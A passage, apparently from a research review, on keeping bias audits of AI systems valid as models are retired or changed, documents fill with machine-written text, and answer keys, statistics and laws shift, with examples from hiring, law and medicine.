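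Google and Mistral had retired their 2025 models, and DeepSeek's was gone from the hosting platform that Facchini used. The successors all still favoured founders from elite universities, but not in the same way. DeepSeek's old model funded elite founders 7 percentage points more often than others, and gave them about 30,000 euros more than other funded founders. Its successor funded them 33 points more often but gave them only about 9,000 euros more. An auditor who kept measuring only the gap among funded founders would have reported an improvement, even though the average gap across all founders, funded or not, had more than doubled, from 31,000 to 75,000 euros.

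With Mistral, the effect size rose from 0.23 to 0.51 even though the gap fell from 24,000 to 20,000 euros. The new model's investments varied much less, and less variation raises the effect size, as it does in WEAT.

The preference for elite universities appeared in all 16 tests with the original company. Facchini also tried six models on six companies, including one that sold second-hand children's clothes, and found the preference in 33 of the 36 combinations. All three exceptions came from GPT-5.6 Sol.

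Two models' preferences changed a lot in five weeks. Claude Fable 5.1's rose from 0.71 to 0.88, although the model's name stayed the same. GPT-5.6 Sol's fell from 0.34 to 0.17, but it had also risen from 0.27 to 0.42 between the two halves of a single test, so its results may simply be erratic. Facchini repeated each test only once, which is not enough to show how much a model's results normally vary. The comparisons for Google, DeepSeek and Mistral also mix the effect of a new model with that of a year's delay, and only DeepSeek's change in the elite preference remained significant after the strictest correction.

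### Version drift, product drift and who controls the model

Facchini distinguishes two ways a provider can make an audit out of date. In version drift, the provider keeps the model but changes how it runs, for example by altering safety filters or default settings. Anthropic did this on 1 July 2026, when it restored Claude Fable 5 with a new safety filter and unchanged weights. In product drift, requests for the named model go to a different model or to none. Since 8 October 2026, requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash have gone to Gemini 3.8 Flash. Google announced this in its changelog, but the model's answers do not indicate the change.

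Facchini also read the public documents of the five providers and the hosting platform. They promised anywhere from no notice (Google) to six months' notice (OpenAI and Mistral) before retiring an established model. OpenAI and Mistral each gave three months instead of six in the one case where Facchini could check. None of the contracts guaranteed a stable model. New York City accepts a bias audit of hiring software for up to a year, which is longer than any of the promised notice periods.

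Facchini uses this to develop a theory of "evidence anchoring", in which how long an audit stays valid depends on where the bias is found and who controls the model. The bias may be specific to one model, or shared by a whole class of models because they were trained on similar data. Either the organisation accountable for the system or a provider decides when the model changes. If the bias is shared across the class and a provider controls the model, the bias persists after the evidence for it has gone out of date. A hospital in that position would be defending its current software with a report on software it no longer uses.

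The theory has weaknesses. Facchini formulated most of it after collecting the first two rounds of data, and tested only the case where a bias is shared and a provider controls the model. GPT-4.1's preference for French names seems to have vanished within a year, so the finding that bias persists applies to elite universities, not to bias in general. In the surgical study, gaps widened around models that nobody had changed, which contradicts Facchini's view that an ordinary audit is enough when an organisation runs the model itself.

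The points about providers apply directly to law and medicine, because a law firm or hospital that rents a model faces the same retirements and redirections whatever it uses the model for. The sizes of the changes may not carry over. The prompt said almost nothing about the founder except a name and a university, so the university could have a large influence on the answer. When Abdullah X supplied clear evidence about each candidate, elite surnames brought no reliable advantage.

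*Judge AI* (2026) gave a language model the cases from an experiment with human judges, and the model followed precedent more accurately than the judges had. Where precedent settles the answer, changing the model may have little effect on how a person is treated. The effect would probably be larger in decisions that allow wide discretion, such as how long a sentence should be or whether a witness is believable.

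In medicine, models of the same class may not share a bias. In Han and colleagues' test, GPT-4 adjusted its kidney estimates for race and Gemini 1.5 Pro hardly did. A hospital that had audited Gemini and then switched to GPT-4 would have introduced a bias that the audit had correctly found to be nearly absent. This failure is more serious than the one Facchini observed, where the old audit's finding that a bias existed still held.

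### Machine-written text in the next corpus

Language models now write some of the documents that later models will learn from. The clearest measurements come from court filings. Shah and Levy took 200 federal civil complaints from each year between 2019 and 2026 and ran them through Pangram, a program that detects machine-written text. It flagged one of the 800 complaints from before 2023, so it rarely flags text written by a lawyer. The share of complaints flagged rose from 1 percent in 2023 to 3.5 percent in 2024, 10.5 percent in 2025 and 18 percent in early 2026. The true figure may well be higher, because the sample came from the RECAP archive, which has few complaints from self-represented people.

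*The New Pro Se* (2026) flagged 13.9 percent of complaints filed since generative AI appeared as likely AI-written, excluding those on standard forms. The flagged complaints contained more citations but were more likely to be dismissed. A model trained to predict outcomes from these documents could learn to associate machine-like phrasing with losing, and then underrate good claims from people who used a chatbot because they couldn't afford a lawyer.

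Judges' own use of AI is harder to measure. In a survey described in LawNext's *Survey Finds Majority of Federal Judges Have Used AI in Their Work* (2026), only 1.8 percent said they had used AI to draft documents filed in cases, such as orders and opinions. But judges' staff also draft documents. Minnesota Lawyer (2026) reports that two federal judges had to correct documents containing false quotations and descriptions, which they blamed on a clerk and an intern who had used AI. A corpus that copied the documents before they were corrected would still contain the errors. According to Axios' *May (A)I approach the bench?* (2026), the researcher Damien Charlotin has counted more than 1,700 cases involving material made up by AI.

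Lawmaking presents a mixed picture:

- Suvanto, McGlinchey and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting undisclosed LLM-generated content in parliamentary texts*, found a steady rise in undisclosed machine-written text in the British and Swedish parliaments from 2022.
- Atkinson and O'Bryan (2026), in *Government AI Use as a Monitoring Primitive*, found no sign of it in a sample of US Federal Register documents about AI. In 2026 documents from China's internet regulator, the detector flagged an average of 13 percent of the text, though few outsiders have checked how well it works in Chinese.

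For medicine, the available figures measure use of AI scribes, which listen to a consultation and draft the note, rather than the number of machine-written words. *Enterprise-wide simultaneous deployment of ambient scribe technology* (Wright, Nall and colleagues, 2025) reports that one large health system offered a scribe to more than 2,400 clinicians in January 2025, and that 20.1 percent of visit notes incorporated its output by the end of March. *AI Scribe Use Modestly Reduces Clinical Documentation Time* (HealthDay, 2026) reports that 21 percent of 8,581 clinicians at five US institutions had adopted one.

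Clinicians are supposed to correct the drafts, but much of the machine's wording probably survives. In a study by Harvey et al. (2026), clinicians said that 84 percent of notes needed changes to less than a quarter of the content. An auditor also can't rely on doctors to pick out the machine-written documents afterwards. In *The detectability paradox*, clinical experts told machine-written reports from human ones with 60 percent accuracy, compared with presumably about 50 percent for guessing and 98 percent for a classifier.

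None of these studies measured whether the machine-written text was more or less biased than the text it replaced, or examined its effect on a later model trained on it. Such text could add bias to the record or remove it. Summaries like those Rickman obtained from Gemma, which understated women's needs, would add a bias that no care worker had put there. A scribe might instead leave out a doctor's disparaging remarks. Suppose doctors use stigmatizing language in 2.5 percent of the notes they write, a scribe does so in 1 percent of the notes it drafts, and the scribe drafts a fifth of all notes. The overall rate falls to 2.2 percent, and an auditor might conclude that doctors had become more respectful even though none of them had changed.

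### When the test itself is out of date

An audit can go out of date even when the documents and model stay the same, if its answer key is outdated. Before 2021, an auditor could reasonably mark a kidney estimate as wrong if it left out the race coefficient. Using that answer key today would wrongly mark estimates that include the coefficient as correct, as MedCalc-Bench did with the older kidney formula. More answer keys may need revising, since *A Decision-Theoretic Perspective on Fairness in Clinical Predictive Models* describes increasing scrutiny of race as a predictor across clinical models.

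A court ruling can make a test's answer key wrong in a day. In 2019, the correct answer on a test of employment law in Georgia would have been that federal law did not forbid firing someone for being gay. In June 2020, the Supreme Court ruled in *Bostock v. Clayton County* that federal law does forbid it. A model that still gave the earlier answer would have passed the test until someone updated the answer key.

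Changes in language are slower and harder to notice. If a hospital tells its staff to stop writing "noncompliant" and they write "chooses not to engage" to mean the same thing, an audit that uses the old word list will show a false improvement. Comparison data can also go out of date. Women's share of an occupation in 2015 is a fair standard for text from 2015, but it could make an accurate description of today's workforce look biased. An auditor can update the word list and the statistics, but a new score might then differ from the old one only because the test has changed.

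## Repeating an audit so that results can be compared

When a test has to change, an auditor can keep the results comparable by running the old and new versions on the same documents. Suppose a hospital's old word list flags 2.5 percent of its notes from 2025 but only 1.5 percent of those from 2027, after staff stopped writing "noncompliant". A longer list that includes "chooses not to engage" flags 2.6 percent of the 2025 notes and 2.5 percent of the 2027 notes. Staff have changed their vocabulary but still criticise patients almost as often. The auditor can make this comparison only if the hospital has kept the 2025 notes.

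Repeating an identical test rarely gives exactly the same number, because training, sampling and a model's answers all involve chance. The auditor needs to know how much the result would vary if nothing had changed before calling a difference real.

### Measuring noise in an embedding

In *AETAS*, Wang (2025) measured this variation in reports of trials at the Old Bailey, London's main criminal court, from 1674 to 1913. Wang grouped the reports by period, mostly decades, and trained a separate word2vec embedding on each group.

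Because word2vec starts from random values, the numbers in separately trained embeddings are not directly comparable. Wang therefore rotated each embedding to match the one for the 1900s as closely as possible. If *X* and *Y* list the embeddings of the same words in two periods, the best rotation *R* is the one that leaves the smallest distance between them:

$$R=\arg\min_{R^{\top}R=I}\lVert YR-X\rVert$$

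A rotation aligns the two embedding spaces without changing how words relate to each other in either one, because it preserves every angle and distance. A word's drift is then one minus the cosine similarity between its two vectors. For "justice", the drift from the 1750s to the 1850s was 0.565, the largest among the seven legal and social words Wang focused on.

To find out how much drift chance alone produces, Wang split each period's reports at random into two halves, trained an embedding on each half, aligned the two and measured the drift between them. Both halves come from the same years, so historical change cannot explain a difference. Wang repeated this 20 times and subtracted the average drift within the two periods, *s*, from the drift between them:

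$$d_{\text{net}}=d_{t,t'}-\frac{s_t+s_{t'}}{2}$$

For "justice", the drift within periods averaged 0.066, leaving a net drift of 0.499. Little of the change is therefore due to which documents happened to be chosen.

Random seeds, the numbers that set the starting values for training, also made little difference. When Wang trained another kind of model with three seeds, the standard deviation of each word's drift across the seeds was 0.03 or less. But the choice of model mattered a great deal, so an auditor who checked only the seeds would have been far too confident in either model's results. The new model carried on training from one period to the next instead of starting afresh, and it gave "transportation" (the punishment of sending convicts overseas) a drift of 0.14, compared with 0.533 in the main analysis. The word appeared 2,283 times in the reports from the 1750s group and 62 times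 in those from the 1850s, so training on the later reports probably changed the new model's representation of it very little.

In a stricter test, Wang shuffled the dates of the texts and found that no word's real drift stood out clearly from the shuffled results (the lowest p-value was 0.18). Wang considers the findings a source of hypotheses rather than proof.

Even a real drift in how a word is used may have nothing to do with attitudes. In the 1750s, witnesses spoke of bringing someone "to justice", while by the 1900s the word mostly appeared in judges' titles, such as "Mr. Justice Bray". Wang also placed words on an axis from mercy to retribution. "Justice" scored −0.14 in the 1900s, slightly towards retribution, but axes built from random words of similar frequency gave scores at least that extreme about 13 percent of the time. The score is therefore poor evidence that the court had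 become harsher.

WEAT doesn't require aligning embeddings, because it compares only cosines within a single embedding, and rotation doesn't change those. It still needs to be run on random halves of the corpus and with repeated seeds. If two random halves of this year's hospital notes have effect sizes of 0.55 and 0.80, a rise from 0.60 last year to 0.70 this year is not evidence of a change in bias.

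### Scoring the same cases with two models

For decisions, the best comparison keeps a copy of the original model. Ceross and Zhu examine how reliably an audit can show whether updates widened or narrowed the gap between two groups. In each period, the updated and original models score the same new cases, so neither can look fairer just because it received easier ones. The auditor calculates each model's gap, *g*, for instance the difference in recall between two groups, and ignores which group did better. The average difference over *T* periods, in percentage points, is:

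$$D=\frac{100}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(\lvert g_{\text{updated},t}\rvert-\lvert g_{\text{original},t}\rvert\right)$$

A positive *D* means that updating made the gap larger than it would otherwise have been. Developers must keep the audit cases out of training and out of every decision about updates. If they choose the update that performs best on the audit cases, that update will look better in the audit than it is.

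The formula can mislead, as Ceross and Zhu show with an example. Suppose the original model has a recall of 50 percent in both groups, and the updated model has 50 percent in one and 55 percent in the other, so the true gap has grown by 5 points. In a sample, the original model will rarely score exactly the same in both groups. It might favour one group by 2 points in one audit and the other by 2 points in the next. The average of these errors is zero, but the average of their absolute values is 2 points.

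With 500 cases of the relevant outcome in one group and 2,000 in the other, the original model's gap of zero appears as 1.99 points on average. The updated model's gap appears as 5.04, hardly inflated at all, because random errors are seldom large enough to reverse a gap of 5 points. The expected estimate of the increase is therefore 5.04 − 1.99, or 3.05 points. Smaller audits can miss nearly all of it:

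| Cases per period in the two groups | True increase in the gap | Expected estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 25 and 100 | 5 points | 0.86 points |
| 100 and 400 | 5 points | 1.67 points |
| 500 and 2,000 | 5 points | 3.05 points |

Averaging ten such periods cuts the random variation by about two thirds but leaves the expected estimate at 3.05, so the auditor becomes more confident in a wrong estimate. Only larger samples within each period reduce this error. If an update had closed a 5-point gap, the same error would make the reduction look smaller than it was. Estimates of each group's own recall do not have this error, which is a good reason to report them next to the gap.

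### More conclusions and more mistakes

An auditor also has to decide when the evidence is strong enough to report a change. Ceross and Zhu used a margin of 0.5 percentage points and calculated an interval of plausible values for *D*. They concluded that the gap had grown if the whole interval lay above 0.5, and that it had shrunk if the whole interval lay below −0.5. Most other results were inconclusive.

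They compared several ways of calculating the interval, all from the same data. In the percentile method, a computer draws 10,000 new samples from the audit cases, recalculates *D* for each, and keeps the middle 95 percent of the results. The basic method flips that range around the original estimate. If the estimate is 3 and the percentile interval runs from 1 to 6, the basic interval runs from 0 to 5. A third version of the method draws smaller samples. The table shows the results of 2,000 simulated audits, each with ten periods of 1,250 cases:

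| Method | Correct conclusions | Wrong conclusions | Inconclusive | Share of conclusions that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Percentile | 78 | 3 | 1,919 | 3.7% |
| Basic | 376 | 43 | 1,581 | 10.3% |
| Basic, smaller samples | 508 | 64 | 1,428 | 11.2% |

Switching from the percentile to the basic method produced nearly five times as many correct conclusions but 14 times as many wrong ones. In 13 of its 43 wrong conclusions, the basic method wrongly indicated a reduction, which is the most dangerous mistake because it may persuade a hospital to stop looking. The percentile method never made this mistake, but it left 96 percent of the audits undecided, even though each used 12,500 cases.

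Neither method is always better. In the example with the true 5-point increase, the percentile method detected a rise in 58 percent of audits and the basic method in 90 percent. In another simulation, with small groups and a true increase of 2 points, the basic method falsely showed a reduction in 109 of 2,000 audits and the percentile method in only 3. An auditor should therefore simulate the planned audit before collecting data, and choose the method before seeing which one gives the preferred result.

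The auditor should also decide in advance how much weight to give each case. Ceross and Zhu compared an updated and an original model on US census records of employment. When every record counted equally, updating reduced the gap in false positive rates between Black and white people by 0.69 points. When each record counted for the number of people it represented, the gap in the same predictions grew by 0.53 points. The false positive rate for Black people rose under both weightings.

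These simulations used simple models that predict yes or no from structured data, so the numbers do not carry over to language models. However, taking absolute values inflates small gaps with any model, including a language model.

### What an auditor can guarantee before an update

In *Auditing Fairness under Model Updates*, Ajarra and Basu (2026) study whether an audit can remain valid after changes that a model's owner declares beforehand. The owner gives the auditor a sample of the current model's decisions and describes the set of models that might replace it. The auditor estimates the difference between two groups' rates of favourable decisions, known as statistical parity, and looks for replacement models that would leave that difference unchanged.

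Weak auditing finds one replacement in the declared set that changes the disparity by no more than an agreed tolerance. Strong auditing finds every such replacement, so the owner can choose any of them. An earlier method by Yan and Zhang (2022) instead required the new model to give the same answers as the old one on a chosen set of cases. Ajarra and Basu object that this would constrain the model so tightly that hardly any useful update could pass.

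For a limited number of possible models, *N*, a weak audit needs at most roughly this many labelled cases, where ε is the tolerated error and δ the accepted chance of exceeding it:

$$m\approx\frac{18}{\varepsilon^{2}}\ln\frac{8N}{\delta}$$

With 1,000 possible models, a tolerance of 5 percentage points and a 5 percent chance of failure, this comes to about 86,000 cases. The number depends much more on the tolerance than on how many models are allowed. Allowing a million models raises it only to about 136,000, while halving the tolerance quadruples it.

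If the declared set is infinite, whether weak auditing is possible depends on how many distinct patterns of unequal treatment its models can produce. Ajarra and Basu define a measure of this, the SP dimension, and prove that weak auditing is possible only when it is finite. An owner who reserves the right to switch to a model of unlimited complexity cannot get a guarantee from the audit.

The guarantee preserves existing disparities, even bad ones. If the current model's approval rate is 20 percentage points lower for one group than for another, every permitted replacement will have about the same gap. The guarantee also assumes that the population stays the same, and it covers only rates of favourable decisions, which are a poor measure in medicine when one group has more of a disease.

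Ajarra and Basu tested the method on records of US criminal defendants and of students, with a simple original model and more complex replacements. With 1,000 cases, the estimated disparity was off by 2.3 points for the defendants and 0.8 for the students. They leave language models to future work. A hospital that rents a language model could not currently use the method anyway, because the provider does not declare which models might replace it.

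### A procedure for repeating the audit

An auditor needs a fixed set of cases to show whether the model has changed, and fresh cases to show how the system treats people now. Suppose a model recommends pain relief to white patients 4 percentage points more often than to Black patients in the fixed cases. Its replacement has a gap of 7 points in the same cases and 9 points in this year's cases. The new model accounts for 3 points of the increase, and changes in the patients or their records account for the other 2. This comparison works even after a provider has retired the old model, as long as the auditor saved its answers.

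Keeping the fixed cases out of training is harder with a rented model, because every test sends them to the provider. The contract should forbid the provider from training on them. Publishing the whole set would let any later developer include it in training data, so it is safer to publish a few examples and a description of the rest.

The record of each result should list the versions of the corpus, embedding model, language model, prompt, settings, word lists and answer key. Facchini recommends that providers attach a model version to every response. An auditor who keeps the full answers as well as the scores can mark the answers again when the answer key changes.

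Some events call for repeating only part of the audit:

| Event | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| A court or hospital adds, removes or rescans documents | Search the changed documents and check what the retrieval system returns |
| A developer replaces the embedding model | Embed every document again and put the same questions to the retrieval system |
| A provider changes or retires the language model | Run the fixed cases on the new model, then fresh ones |
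| A court, legislature or medical body changes a rule | Correct the answer key and mark the saved answers again |
| Staff change their terminology | Run the old and new word lists on both old and new documents |

The auditor should set the margin before seeing the results. Ceross and Zhu recommend basing it on the consequences of errors for each group and on the views of the people affected. A difference of half a point might matter little for a routine appointment reminder but a great deal for a sepsis alarm. They also recommend reporting both models' results for each group, the number of cases behind each result, and how the auditor calculated the uncertainty. The auditor must be able to report an inconclusive result, which is not evidence that the system is fair. Nobody has yet tested their checklist in a working organisation.

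### What the law requires

Employers in New York City may not use automated software to screen candidates unless an independent auditor has examined it within the past year, according to *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, a page from the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection. The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each sex, each racial or ethnic group, and each combination of the two, by dividing the group's selection rate by that of the group with the highest rate. If the software selects 30 percent of women and 40 percent of men, the ratio for women is 0.75.

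Under NYC DCWP's guidance, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), one year's ratio is hard to compare with the next. Auditors can pool data from several employers, even if those employers hire for different jobs, so a ratio can change just because different employers contributed data. The city sets no standard for statistical significance. It also lets auditors leave out any group that makes up less than 2 percent of the data, an odd cutoff because it ignores how many people are in the group. An employer with 100,000 applicants could leave out a group of 1,900, which is ample for a reliable rate, while an employer with 200 must include a group of six, where one extra selection moves the rate by 17 points.

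The audit law requires employers to publish a summary of the results but not to act on bad results, although other laws forbid discrimination. Its text on intro.nyc requires an audit of "such tool" in the year before use, so it is unclear whether software with a new model inside counts as the same tool.

DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that New York State's comptroller judged enforcement of the law "ineffective" in December 2025, partly because the responsible city department's compliance reviews were inaccurate. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the department has since become more aggressive in its enforcement generally.

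The EU's AI Act is broader and will require providers of high-risk systems to look for and correct biases in their data, then monitor each system after release under a written plan. These duties were due to start in August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the main requirements, including those on data. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to listed uses such as hiring and the administration of justice, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The European Commission must publish guidance on monitoring plans, including a template, by 2 September 2027.

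Changes to a system matter more under the EU's rules than under New York's. The AI Act requires a new conformity assessment (a check that a system meets the Act's requirements) after a substantial modification. Changes to a system that continues to learn are exempt if the provider described them at the first assessment. These changes resemble the declared updates that Ajarra and Basu study, but the exemption does not depend on a mathematical guarantee.

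High-risk systems already on the market when the duties begin are mostly exempt until their design changes significantly, though those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. Davis and colleagues' study of surgery contradicts the apparent assumption behind this exemption, that an unchanged system stays as safe as it was. The exemption also gives a provider a reason to delay fixing an old system if the repair would make it subject to all the duties.

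In 2024, the US Department of Health and Human Services issued a rule on clinical decision tools under the section of the Affordable Care Act that bans discrimination. As issued, the rule required hospitals and other recipients of federal health funding to make reasonable, ongoing efforts to identify tools that use traits such as race, sex or age, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from them. It set no audit interval or statistical measure. The requirement to identify tools clearly covers the old kidney formula. It does not cover a tool that uses none of these traits, even if that tool disadvantages one group, although the general ban on discrimination would still apply.

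### Choosing when to repeat an audit

A yearly deadline is easy to enforce, because a regulator only has to check the date of the last audit. Yearly audits also catch gradual changes in patients or language that no single event marks. But if a provider replaces a model a week after its audit, the new model can go unaudited for almost a year. Tying audits to changes, as Facchini recommends, solves that problem only if somebody announces the change, and a provider could avoid an audit by describing a major update as a minor one.

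Time and staffing limit both approaches. Ajarra and Basu cite earlier research in which a full audit could take several months because engineers, lawyers and compliance staff had to take part. If an audit starts when a provider gives three months' notice that it will withdraw a model, it might finish after the model has gone. Collecting enough cases can also be slow. Ceross and Zhu's largest example needs 2,500 people with the relevant outcome in every period. If one patient in ten has that outcome, a hospital needs at least 25,000 patients per period, and more if the smaller group is under a fifth of them.

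A sensible compromise is to run the fixed cases automatically every month and do a full audit once a year and after any major change. But if each monthly check has a 5 percent chance of a false alarm and the checks are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 46 percent. Ceross and Zhu point to a method by Chugg and colleagues (2023) that controls false alarms across repeated checks. A simpler safeguard is to retest with new cases after a monthly alarm before announcing anything.

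An outside auditor can do little of this without the owner's cooperation. Ragnedda and Ruiu argue that when public bodies buy a system, their contracts should guarantee access, including access to change logs, incident reports and independent testing. A small hospital may have little power to demand such terms, which is a reason for hospitals to buy together or for regulators to set the terms.

Audits that compare people by race or health also need data that privacy law protects. New York does not allow auditors to infer applicants' race or sex, so people who leave the question blank are counted only as "unknown". This avoids errors such as those made by guessing ethnicity from surnames, but if many people decline to answer, the ratios describe only those who did, and they may not be typical.

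The European Union now allows providers and users of AI systems to process sensitive data to detect and correct bias when other data, including synthetic data, would not be enough. They must protect the data, keep it from other parties, and delete it once they have corrected the bias or the data's retention period ends. These conditions protect patients but make repeated audits harder. A hospital that deletes its test cases after fixing a problem cannot run them on the next model. An outside auditor may have to send the test software to the hospital and receive only the totals.

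Invented cases avoid both difficulties. Han and colleagues tested kidney estimates on 20,000 imaginary patients, whose records include nobody's personal data, so an auditor can keep them indefinitely and share them with other hospitals. Such cases work well for measuring how a model responds to a stated race, but they cannot reveal a bias that depends on clues in real notes, such as which patients' bruises a nurse wrote down. A hospital therefore still needs some real records for each full audit.
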